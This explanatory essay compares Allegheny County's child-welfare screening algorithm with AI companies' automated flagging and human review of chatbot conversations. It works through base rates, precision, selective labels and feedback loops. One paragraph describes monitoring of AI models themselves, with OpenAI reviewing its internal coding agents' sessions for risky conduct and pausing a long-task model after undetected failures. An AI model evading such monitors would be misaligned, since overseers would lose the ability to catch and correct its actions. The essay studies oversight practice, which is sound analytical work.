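# Lessons from welfare risk-scoring for automated flagging and human review of AI conversations

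## How child-welfare screening and AI conversation monitoring work

AI conversation monitoring is the automatic scanning of chatbot conversations for signs of violence, child abuse, self-harm and other serious misuse. Companies automate the first check because no staff could read everything users type. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claimed over a billion weekly users in September 2026, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*.

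The conversation monitor is the system that scans conversations and flags some conversations or accounts for human review. A reviewer at the company then reads the flagged conversation and decides whether to dismiss it, pass it on for closer study or act on it. Most actions involve only the company and the user, such as closing an account. In a few cases, the company warns a parent or reports the user to law enforcement (a police referral).

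OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no earlier total for comparison, no breakdown by kind of threat and no count of the conversations it had drawn them from. OpenAI has promised a first Community Safety Report for early 2027 but has not listed the measures it will contain. Outsiders therefore know the steps of the process fairly well but very little about how often each step goes wrong.

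Child welfare is a useful comparison because agencies have used a similar system for a decade and have let researchers study it. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), an algorithm that scores reports of possible abuse or neglect before a person decides whether to investigate. In both settings, a quick automated judgement comes before a slower human one, the information is incomplete, and mistakes in either direction hurt people. An agency can miss a child in danger or intrude on a family that has done nothing wrong, while an AI company can miss a planned attack or report a novelist to the police over a piece of fiction. The research on child welfare includes a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, and a study of a software fault that showed Allegheny's staff wrong scores. No AI company has published anything comparable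 about its reviewers.

### A hotline report in Allegheny County

A hotline report, which agencies usually call a "referral", is an allegation of child abuse or neglect made to an agency. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) applies to reports that Pennsylvania classifies as general protective services, which the county can legally choose to investigate or dismiss. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the procedure in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). The department runs and defends the tool, so the paper is more reliable as a description of the rules than as an evaluation of them.

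When a neighbour calls to say that two children are often alone at night, the call-screening unit records the allegation, the children's names and the name of the adult allegedly responsible. It checks these details with the caller and against official sources, and adds any household members the caller left out. It then looks everyone up in the county's Data Warehouse, which combines administrative records from different services.

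Once the file is complete, the call screener handling the report runs the AFST and gets a score from 1 to 20. A higher score means a higher estimated chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, which is used as a proxy for the harm the county worries about. The developers built the first version of the tool from nearly 77,000 hotline reports made between 2010 and 2014, with 800 pieces of administrative data available for each, such as earlier reports about the same people.

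The screener does not always see the number. Two rules cover the ends of the scale:

- If the score is 18 to 20 and at least one child in the household is under 16, the screen shows a "high-risk protocol" label in place of the number. The software sets the decision to screen in, which means opening an investigation.
- If the score is 1 to 12 and every child is 7 or older, the screen shows a "low-risk protocol" label. The software sets the decision to screen out, which means closing the report without an investigation.

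In all other cases the software sets no default. If the neighbour's report scores 10 and the children are 9 and 12, the default is to screen out. If they are 4 and 9, there is no default because one child is under 7, and the screener has to decide, using the score as one piece of information among several.

An intake supervisor can override either default, and the department says supervisors do so regularly. Screeners and supervisors make the final decision in every case. Allegheny County's public page on the system, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, also lists responses short of an investigation, such as offering services to the family.

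If the county screens the report in, a different worker investigates. Neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score, so it doesn't directly influence whether the investigator finds maltreatment or whether a child is removed from home. The county concludes that the score has no effect on these outcomes, but it has an indirect effect because it helps determine which families are investigated, and the agency is unlikely to find maltreatment in families it doesn't investigate.

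The case for a screening tool rests on how screeners worked without one. Before 2016, they had to consult the same records by hand, and they make more than 80 decisions a day. The department found that they had screened in almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here appears to mean the score the model would have given, so the finding supports using the tool only if that score is a fair measure. Los Angeles County and three counties in Colorado have since adopted similar tools.

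### A conversation at OpenAI

OpenAI described its procedure in *Our commitment to community safety*, posted on 28 April 2026. The procedure begins with automated tools that examine both what users write and how they behave. They include classifiers, which sort text or images into categories such as threatening and harmless, and reasoning models, which work through a passage in steps before reaching a verdict. OpenAI also uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files, and blocklists of forbidden items. Reports from users and other outsiders can also start a case, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, a page updated in May 2026.

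In the next stage, contextual review, a trained reviewer reads the flagged passage along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. OpenAI says it does this because a machine can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. People discuss violence in fiction, in history lessons and after watching the news.

The reviewer can dismiss the flag, give it low priority, escalate the case to a more serious stage, or find that the user has broken the rules or may be about to commit violence. If an offence warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to cut off access immediately. It may also close the person's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal. OpenAI's earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) described the reviewers of threats to others as a small team with authority to ban accounts.

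Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, assessing the overall risk with structured criteria that OpenAI has not specified. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. OpenAI deliberately keeps its criteria flexible, so a user need not have named a target, a weapon and a time. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. In 2025 the company wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons.

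OpenAI may notify a parent who has linked an account to a teenager's when its system and reviewers detect possible acute distress. The notice contains only what the parent needs to keep the teenager safe, and the parent cannot read the conversation. Constantin reported in *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) that OpenAI later extended these notices, effective in July, to linked accounts that it deactivates over violent threats or acts. Adults can name a trusted contact. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT*, an automated system first detects possible self-harm, the user then gets a message saying that the company may notify the contact, and a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation.

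Some responses do not require a reviewer. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and that several such endings may lead to a temporary account pause. In November the company added warning screens and 24-hour suspensions for users who try to obtain material that sexualises children.

It is hard for outsiders to establish how closely practice follows the description. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a testing body within the non-profit Common Sense Media, tested the parental notices in 2026. Its testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with linked parents, and no alert arrived. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversation. The institute took this to suggest that alerts depend on accumulated history and not on the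 severity of what a teenager writes, which may be right. But a parent who receives no alert cannot tell whether the monitor missed the conversation or a reviewer read it and dismissed it, and the two failures would need different fixes.

### What Anthropic publishes

*Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), published by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, describes a system that does more before a person looks at a conversation. Its classifiers are Claude models, each prompted or specially trained to detect one type of violation during the conversation. If a classifier detects an apparent attempt to write malware, the system can add to the standing instructions that govern Claude's replies. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop the reply. Anthropic issues warnings and closes accounts later, when it looks into patterns of violations.

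Misuse may be apparent only across an account's exchanges, as when a series of ordinary-looking requests turns out to be a large automated influence operation. To look for possible cyber misuse, Anthropic therefore has a model summarise each interaction and then analyses the summaries together.

Anthropic and OpenAI emphasize different roles for human staff. *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older Anthropic page, describes rules and thresholds that trigger automated actions as well as reviews, with people auditing the automated systems and deciding edge cases. OpenAI's April post says that trained staff assess whatever the monitor flags. The difference may be smaller than it seems, because OpenAI's moderation page says only that its team "may review" flagged content.

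Anthropic also bans so many accounts that people probably cannot weigh every case at length. It banned 11.4 million between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The total includes accounts that broke other terms, such as the rules on where Claude is available, and Anthropic does not separate the bans that a person decided from the rest.

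Anthropic does break down its child-safety reports by detection tool. Of the 15,079 reports it sent in the same six months to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such material, 12,614 came from hash-matching and 2,018 from a classifier for images not yet in any database. A hash match leaves a reviewer little to judge because someone has already identified the image. The classifier's output is an estimate, and a person's intentions are even harder to estimate. Anthropic has published less about police referrals. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, a post on his own site, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counted two referrals within six weeks and found no public threshold for either.

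Companies have begun to apply the same structure to the conduct of their own models. Tarre's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that after OpenAI's internal coding agents finish a session, a model reviews their tool use and reasoning and sends suspicious sessions to people. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that the company had paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after failures that its earlier tests had not captured, and had added monitoring of whole runs before restoring limited access. These systems monitor models rather than people, but someone still has to decide which sessions people should review and whether the reviewers judge them well.

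### Scores, thresholds and errors

A score is a model's numerical estimate of how likely or how serious a problem is. A threshold is the score at which something happens, such as a flag or a default decision. The AFST has an upper threshold of 18 and a lower threshold of 12. The resulting errors have standard names, which are easiest to define with an invented example. Suppose a monitor scans 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are actually dangerous.

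| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The 160 harmless conversations that the monitor flagged are false positives. The 10 dangerous ones that it passed over are false negatives. Four ratios follow:

- The base rate is the share of all cases that are real: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real: 40 out of 200, or 20%.
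- Recall is the share of real cases that the monitor flags: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the monitor flags: 160 out of 950, or about 17%.

People often confuse precision with the false positive rate. In the example, the monitor flags only 17% of harmless conversations, but four in five of its flags are wrong. Precision drops further as the base rate falls, and for planned attacks the base rate is far below 5%.

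Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the company raises it so that the monitor flags only 60 conversations, 25 of them dangerous, precision rises to 42% and recall drops to 50%, so reviewers waste less time but never see half of the dangerous conversations. Anthropic makes a tradeoff of this kind for particular users. It says in *Our Approach to User Safety* that it may temporarily make its detection models more sensitive for users who repeatedly break the rules. It also acknowledges that its filters produce false positives and false negatives.

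A better model can improve precision without reducing recall. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (OpenAI, November 2026) announced a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which scores each unfamiliar image to guide human reviewers. *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (Technopolis News, 2026) reported that in early tests with partner companies, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images while catching the same number of abusive ones, and its flags were twice as likely to be right.

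In the invented example, 48% fewer flags would mean 104 instead of 200, still including 40 real cases, so precision would nearly double, from 20% to 38%. The two improvements in the announcement are therefore the same improvement described in two ways. If the number of real cases caught stays the same and the number of flags falls by about half, each remaining flag is about twice as likely to be right. Readers can't work out the starting precision from these figures, which would fit a rise from 2% to 4% or from 45% to 90%. They can't work out recall either, because "the same number" doesn't show how many abusive images the old and new methods both missed.

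Appeals are another partial measure. Users contested 398,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, and the company reversed 42,000, or about 11% of the appeals. In the previous six months, it had reversed 1,700 out of 52,000, or about 3%, according to the January edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The increase might reflect more mistaken bans, more generous handling of appeals or a different mix of offences. In both periods fewer than 4% of bans led to an appeal, and some people with a good case surely never appealed. The number of reversals is therefore roughly a minimum for the number of false positives. It doesn't measure false negatives, because only banned users can appeal.

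### Where the two arrangements differ

Human review affects these errors differently in the two settings. Call screeners in Allegheny County handle every hotline report, including those with low scores, and can argue for an investigation that the score does not support. An AI company's reviewers can clear many of the 160 false positives in the example, but they see the 10 dangerous conversations that the monitor missed only if someone else reports them, much as a screener learns of a case only if someone calls the hotline.

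The AFST score draws on administrative records, but the screener also has the caller's account of what is happening in the home now. Someone reviewing an AI conversation mostly reads the same text that set off the monitor, with more of the surrounding conversation. The reviewer may well understand that text better, but has no one to ask for more information. Agreement between screener and score is therefore somewhat more informative than agreement between reviewer and monitor, at least where the caller's account is reliable.

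The decisions also have different consequences. When a screener screens in a hotline report, someone who has not seen the score starts an inquiry. At an AI company, the first reviewer may impose the penalty, and the user can explain on appeal.

| | Allegheny County | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the case | A caller who suspects abuse or neglect | Usually the monitor; sometimes a report from a user or outsider |
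| What the machine assesses | Administrative records on the people in the report | Conversation text, uploaded files and account behaviour |
| Which cases a person sees | Every hotline report | Flagged or reported cases, and possibly not all of those |
| Scale | More than 80 screening decisions a day | Over a billion weekly users at ChatGPT; about 63,000 account bans a day at Anthropic |
| Published decision rules | Score and age limits for two defaults, which supervisors may override | General criteria, without numerical thresholds |
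| What the machine can do alone | Set a default for staff to confirm or override | Block or steer a reply; at OpenAI, also end a chat |
| What follows a positive decision | An investigation, which may lead to services or a child's removal | A warning or ban; in some cases a notice to a parent or trusted contact, or a police referral |

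## What the score is trained to predict

A predictive model is trained on past cases with recorded outcomes. To train one on child abuse itself, an agency would need thousands of old hotline reports and a reliable record of which children were harmed when nobody intervened. An AI company would need a similar record linking conversations to later violence. These records don't exist, because much abuse is never discovered, and agencies and companies don't leave alarming cases alone to see what happens. Developers therefore use a proxy label, a recorded event that stands in for the harm.

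The worst outcomes are also too rare to train on. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019), a collection of reports by the tool's developers and evaluators, counted 21 children who died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a hotline report made between April 2010 and February 2015. Staff had screened out 10 of them. The developers could not use confirmed findings of maltreatment either, because these are not very meaningfully defined for the kind of report the AFST scores.

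### Why Allegheny County changed the target

The first version of the AFST combined two models. One estimated the chance that, if the county screened out the current hotline report, the child would be the subject of another within two years, which the developers called re-referral. The other estimated the chance that, if the county screened the report in, the child would be removed from home within two years. The models were based on nearly 77,000 records, each describing one child named in one report. The records came from 36,840 separate reports (Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2018, *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*). The developers kept 71 variables for the removal model and 59 for the re-referral model.

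Screeners saw only the highest score that either model gave any child in the report. In the county's example, an older child scores 12 for removal and 15 for re-referral, and a younger child scores 7 and 11. The screener sees only the 15, which reflects the older child's chance of being re-referred through another phone call.

The county stopped using the re-referral score in December 2018. People in a custody dispute may call the hotline repeatedly about the same issue, so a high score could reflect a quarrel between parents rather than danger to a child. Screeners often felt that reports with high re-referral scores didn't need investigating. When the developers compared scores with hospital injuries, the re-referral score added no information beyond the removal score. The county also worried about racial disparities, since Black children are most overrepresented at the reporting stage.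 Pennsylvania had also expanded who must report suspected abuse, and a model built on earlier reports could not account for the resulting surge.

The county had defended re-referral by arguing that calls come from the community, not the agency. Re-referral was more independent of the agency than the other proxy, but it was a worse measure of harm.

### What removal measures

Removal is serious, and the county records it reliably. Chouldechova and colleagues, who include developers of the tool, say it was also chosen because call screeners don't decide it. If the model predicted something the screeners controlled, they could make its predictions come true by acting on them. The county adds that a judge orders each removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county, which makes the outcome "reasonably independent" of the agency.

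That defence is limited, because the judge rules on families that the agency has already investigated, and the developers themselves describe removal as a sign that child protection workers were worried enough to take the child away. Removal misses children whose abuse nobody discovers and children who would have been in danger but stayed safely at home because their family got help. It also includes any children whom a court removed without good reason.

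In a thought experiment that Chouldechova and colleagues call the oracle test, we imagine an oracle that knows with certainty which children will enter foster care, and ask which worries remain. The worry about the proxy remains in full, because the oracle would reproduce every mistaken removal and every missed case. In the test data for the second version, courts removed about 55% of the children with the top score of 20 within two years. That figure is the tool's precision for removal at that score, among investigated reports, but nobody knows its precision for abuse.

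Even accuracy at predicting removal was hard to measure. The developers first reported that a child who was later removed had a higher score than one who wasn't about 77% of the time. They then noticed that siblings from the same report could be split between the training and test data. Siblings usually share an outcome, so the test was too easy. In a reconstruction of the model with a corrected split, the figure was 74%. A company testing a conversation monitor could make the same mistake by splitting one user's conversations between training and test data.

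### Selective labels

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, use the term "selective labels" for a problem that arises when past decisions hide the true outcome of some cases. In Allegheny County it develops as follows:

1. A hotline report comes in, and staff investigate it or close it.
2. If they investigate, they may find danger and a court may remove the child. The county's records show whether this happened within two years.
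3. If they close the report, they usually learn nothing more about the home unless someone calls again.
4. The developers train the removal model on investigated reports, where the outcome is visible.
5. The county then uses the model to score every new report, including the kinds that staff used to close.

For the second version, the developers had 82,211 records and used the 45,801 that staff had screened in. They did not use the other 44% to train the model.

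Suppose an agency receives 100 reports of type A and 100 of type B, and 20 of each type involve a child in real danger. Staff investigate 80 of the A reports and 20 of the B reports, chosen more or less at random, and a court removes every endangered child they find. That produces 16 removals in group A and 4 in group B. A developer who counted uninvestigated reports as safe would conclude that children in group A were four times as likely to be in danger. Using only investigated reports avoids this error, because the removal rate is then 20% in both groups (16 of 80 and 4 of 20).

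But screeners don't choose at random. Suppose they investigate the 20 B reports in which the caller sounds most frightened, and 10 of those children turn out to be in danger. The model has no record of the caller's voice, so it estimates the risk for all B reports at 50% when the true figure is 20%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that standard statistical corrections often fail even when the data contain everything the decision-makers knew. One reason is that if staff always close a certain kind of report, there are no outcomes of that kind to give more weight to. Bail researchers can get around part of the problem because courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so a lenient judge's decisions show what happens to people whom a strict judge would have detained. Allegheny's screeners and supervisors work side by side and influence one another's decisions, so the method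 doesn't carry over directly. In preliminary work, Chouldechova and colleagues found that their models performed well on closed reports when the family was soon reported again and investigated. It is harder to tell how well the models perform for families nobody called about again.

Decisions can change outcomes as well as hide them. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) discusses this separate problem, using the AFST as an example. If an investigation leads to drug treatment for a parent and the child stays at home, the training data show no removal for that family, even though it might have ended up in court without the treatment.

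### A check against hospital injuries

The best answer to these doubts is to compare the scores with an outcome that the agency doesn't control. In *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model*, Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues did this for 47,305 children named in Allegheny hotline reports between April 2010 and May 2016. The team, which again included developers of the tool, linked the children's scores to emergency visits and admissions at Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh and compared children in the highest 5% of risk with those in the lowest half.

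| Hospital encounters per 1,000 children | Highest 5% of risk | Lowest 50% of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 14.5 | 4.9 |
| Injury from abuse | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Suicide attempt or self-harm | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The researchers also looked for a link between the score and childhood cancer, and found none. Abuse and neglect don't cause childhood cancer, so a link would have suggested that the score was partly picking out children who used this hospital more.

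An analysis in the Allegheny County Department of Human Services collection gave weaker results. It compared children in high-risk reports with all the others, including those with middling scores, and counted only hospital visits after the report. The odds of an abuse injury were 1.46 times as high in the high-risk group, and the odds of any injury 1.73 times as high. In the cancer test, among children who were not Black, the odds of a cancer visit were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group, slightly more than the 1.60 for abuse injuries. The cancer estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.16 to 2.43, but it means hospital use could explain some of the pattern.

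The hospital data make it hard to argue that the score predicts only the agency's own behaviour. They are much weaker evidence about neglect, which often leaves no injury to treat. They also don't make a high score strong evidence about any one child, since about 998 of every 1,000 children in the top group had no recorded visit for an abuse injury. Medical records are also incomplete. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* found that models built only on claims to Medicaid, the public health insurance for Americans on low incomes, identified abuse and neglect with low-to-moderate accuracy.

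### Where the labels for conversations come from

*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists child welfare and social media moderation among the fields with selective labels. The problem is worse for AI companies, because they seldom learn what a user did after closing the chat. Their labels mostly come from people or models applying written definitions.

A reviewer at OpenAI can tell from the text of a conversation whether a user has broken the company's policies, but judging whether the user may carry out an act of violence requires a forecast. OpenAI's April 2026 post does not describe any step for checking these forecasts against later events.

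Anthropic uses a classifier to look for users who might benefit from crisis support and show them a banner with helplines. The classifier is designed to flag fiction about suicide as well as users who may be suicidal, and Anthropic's protocol on self-harm also includes people asking how to help someone else. This is a sensible label for a banner, since an unnecessary banner does the user little harm. It would be a poor basis for alerting a parent, because it doesn't distinguish a novelist from a person in crisis.

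The validation work that companies published in 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns the chatbot's replies, not the monitor. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes detailed guides, reviewed by outside clinicians, to the signs of conditions such as psychosis and suicidal thinking. The company estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. This estimate measures how many users had conversations that fit a definition, not how many went on to attempt suicide. Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were desirable. OpenAI gave no such figure for whether the user was in danger, and there is little reason to expect agreement on that to be higher.

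OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced short, model-written notes that carry warning signs of self-harm or violence from one conversation to the next. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI also tested ChatGPT's replies in simulated high-risk conversations. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.5 replied appropriately to 98.6% of test messages involving clear risk of suicide or self-harm. Anthropic's protocol mentions regular evaluation of the detection systems but gives no results.

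Work on other chatbots uses similar substitutes for the truth. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) got around the lack of outcomes by simulating users. The researchers assigned ten simulated people a level of suicide risk, generated 90 conversations between them and chatbots, and had six clinicians rate the conversations. The correct risk level is known in such a test only because the researchers assigned it. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) studies real users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot. A fast model picks out messages that may involve self-harm, and a slower language model checks them. In this system, "confirmed" risk means only that the second model agreed with the first.

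None of the OpenAI or Anthropic documents compares flags with later suicide attempts or attacks, as the Pittsburgh study compared scores with injuries.

### How a reviewer's mistake becomes training data

OpenAI says it strengthens its detection methods in response to the usage it observes, and Anthropic says it updates its classifiers based on how people use its models. It is unclear from these statements how far reviewers' verdicts serve as training labels. If they do, the monitor can learn to repeat reviewers' mistakes.

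Suppose a monitor flags 104 conversations about an armed attack on an office. Four of the users are planning one and the other 100 are writing fiction. A hurried reviewer recognises all four plans but also mistakes one story in four for a plan, so 29 conversations enter the training data as threats, 25 of them wrongly. The retrained monitor reacts more strongly to such stories, and the next month it flags 200 of them along with four real plans. The reviewer makes mistakes at the same rate and marks 54 of the 204 as threats. Precision measured by the reviewer's verdicts has barely changed, from 28% to 26%, although true precision has halved, from about 4% to 2%.

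The opposite mistake is harder to notice. If the reviewer dismisses a real plan because the user called it a screenplay, the retrained monitor will score similar conversations lower. Once those scores fall below the threshold, reviewers no longer see such conversations, whereas they still see false alarms and might recognise them as mistakes.

Workload makes both mistakes more likely. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* described a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of ChatGPT messages. How people record their judgement matters too. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared caseworkers' ratings on an older risk form from Washington State with the notes on the same cases. Where the notes described an unsafe home, caseworkers recorded no risk on the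 form 31.5% of the time. Some of these mismatches may have had good reasons, but a model trained on the form would not have that information. The strongest predictor of a family's overall risk rating was the parent's cooperation with the agency, so friction with a caseworker could be recorded as danger to a child.

The AFST has some protection against this loop. A screener's decision determines whether an outcome becomes visible, but an investigator who hasn't seen the score, and then a judge, decide what that outcome is. An AI company could get part of the same protection if the people who label its training conversations don't know the monitor's score or the first reviewer's verdict.

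### What a ban or police referral hides

Bail decisions are the standard example of an action that makes it impossible to check whether it was justified. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that once a court detains a defendant before trial, nobody can observe what that person would have done if released. Banning a user leaves even more unobserved in one respect, because detention prevents most crimes outside the jail, while a banned user can still carry out an attack or continue planning it with another chatbot, and the company can no longer see the conversation.

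Police referrals make the outcome still harder to interpret. Two users might write the same threat when only one of them means it. If the company reports both, officers visit both, and no attack follows, its records of the two cases will be identical, even though the referral may have prevented an attack in one and only frightened someone in the other. Labelling both as real threats trains the monitor to flag the harmless user again, while labelling both as false alarms trains it to ignore the dangerous one. The company can observe more after a dismissed flag because the user keeps the account, but it will usually learn of an attack only from the police or the press.

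Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, reported that a Florida woman faced a second-degree felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. The charge means that the authorities took her words seriously enough to prosecute, not that she would have hurt anyone. If Anthropic labelled her conversation as a true case of planned violence because of the charge, it would be using an official response as a proxy for harm, much as the AFST uses removal.

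## Rare events, thresholds and false alarms

Very few people who write to a chatbot about violence are planning any. A monitor can therefore be accurate by ordinary standards and most of the conversations it flags will still be harmless, even with perfect labels.

### Precision and the base rate

The effect follows from counting. Imagine a monitor that scans N conversations.

- N × base rate of them are real cases. The monitor flags a share equal to its recall, which makes N × base rate × recall true flags.
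- N × (1 − base rate) of them are harmless. The monitor flags a share equal to its false positive rate, which makes N × (1 − base rate) × false positive rate false flags.

Dividing the true flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ [(base rate × recall) + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate]

If 10 of a million conversations contain a real threat, a monitor with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% will flag 9 of the threats and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless conversations. Its precision is 9 out of about 1,009, or just under 0.9%. More than 99% of its flags are wrong even though it correctly passes 99.9% of harmless conversations.

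If 10% of the conversations were real threats, the same monitor would produce 90,000 true flags and 900 false ones, a precision of 99%.

Better recall would hardly help in the first case, since a monitor that caught all 10 threats would still have a precision of only 1%. Lowering the false positive rate would help far more, but the rate would have to fall from 1,000 in a million to about 9 in a million for half the flags to be right. OpenAI made a similar point in a footnote to its October 2025 figures on distressed users. It compared its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It said it had to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

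### What a reviewer adds

If a reviewer then reads all 1,009 flags and keeps 80% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones, about 7 real threats and 50 harmless conversations remain. Precision rises from 0.9% to about 13%, but seven in eight of the remaining cases are still false alarms. The recall of the whole process falls from 90% to 72% because the reviewer dismisses about two of the real threats.

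This calculation assumes that the monitor and the reviewer make independent mistakes, so the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge the harmless conversations the monitor flagged than any others. That is optimistic, because the false flags are the harmless conversations that look most like threats. If the reviewer upheld 20% of these false flags, 200 would remain and precision would be about 3.5%. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer reads the thousandth flag as carefully as the first.

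A list of 57 conversations that includes 7 real threats is a good starting point for a closer investigation, but it should not be sent to the police. To reach 90% precision, a further stage that kept nine in ten of the real threats would have to remove more than 98% of the harmless cases.

### Why hotline reports are different

A call screener starts with a much higher base rate, because a teacher, neighbour or relative has already picked the family out. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services published removal rates for the groups that the first version of the AFST would have created among past reports:

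| Group | Share of reports | Child removed within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 1.8% |
| Medium | 28% | 4.4% |
| High | 27% | 8.9% |
| Mandatory screen-in | 24% | 22.3% |
| All reports | 100% | 9.7% |

Even in the low group, removal was twice as common as real threats are among the flags in the example. Removal is an imperfect proxy for harm, but a tool that predicts it is looking for something far more common than ten cases in a million.

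The second version shows that a high base rate can keep precision fairly high even when the false positive rate is substantial. In test data on investigated reports, the high-risk rule flagged about 24% of reports, including just over half of those that led to a removal. A child was removed in 47.6% of the flagged reports according to the department's table, or about 43% according to its text. These figures imply a base rate of about one in five and a false positive rate of 16% to 18%. The imaginary conversation monitor's false positive rate is less than a hundredth of that, yet its precision is about 50 times lower.

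This advantage disappears in child welfare when the target is death or near-fatal injury, which appeared in about 0.1% of the county's records. The county chose the first mandatory threshold to capture as many of these cases as possible. The threshold captured 49% of them but also covered 24% of all reports, so its precision for these outcomes was roughly 0.2%. Some of the injuries had happened before the report, so these figures don't cleanly measure forecasting.

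The base rate is also lower when no caller has filtered the cases. For a separate model that predicts involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation within a year, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists a base rate of 0.47% in the county. AI companies receive some reports from users and other outsiders, and these probably contain a larger share of real cases than an automatic scan does. A company that publishes one precision figure for reports and scans combined could therefore make its monitor look better than it is.

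### How common distress is on ChatGPT

Base rates also vary with what a monitor looks for. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, compared with the 0.15% whose conversations explicitly indicated potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% was over a million people a week, as TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) pointed out, and 0.07% was about 560,000. Some people belong to both groups.

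The next table applies the same imaginary monitor, with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate, to a million users. The figures for planned violence and for the last row are invented.

| What the monitor looks for | Real cases | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned violence | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Signs of psychosis or mania | 700 | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 1,500 | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
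| Something that affects one user in ten | 100,000 | 90,000 | 900 | 99% |

For suicidal planning, the monitor's precision is tolerable and the main difficulty is volume. With 800 million users, it would produce almost 1.9 million flags a week, far more than a small team could read. This is probably one reason companies mostly respond to distress automatically, through the chatbot's own replies and messages listing helplines, and reserve human review for cases that look acute.

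The estimates are vulnerable to false positives. OpenAI warned that small differences in how it measures such rare conversations could change the numbers significantly. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.15% would flag 0.15% of users for suicidal planning even if none of them showed any. OpenAI did not publish the error rates of the system behind its estimates, so outsiders can't correct the estimates for false positives.

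The base rate also depends on whether a monitor judges users or single messages. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% indicated possible psychosis or mania. A monitor that scores each message has a lower base rate and many chances to be wrong about the same person. If each harmless message independently has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, someone who sends 100 such messages a week has an almost 10% chance of at least one false flag that week. Real errors are likely to cluster, so a crime writer may be flagged repeatedly while most users are never flagged.

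### Setting a threshold by risk

One way to choose a threshold is to compare the harm from overlooking a real case with the harm from a needless review. If p is the chance that a case is real, a review is worthwhile when p times the first harm exceeds (1 − p) times the second. A company that considers an overlooked threat 1,000 times as bad as a needless review should review any conversation with more than a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a real threat. By that standard, a precision of 0.9% is acceptable for a review queue, because reviewers read about 111 harmless conversations for each real threat, and the company would accept up to 1,000.

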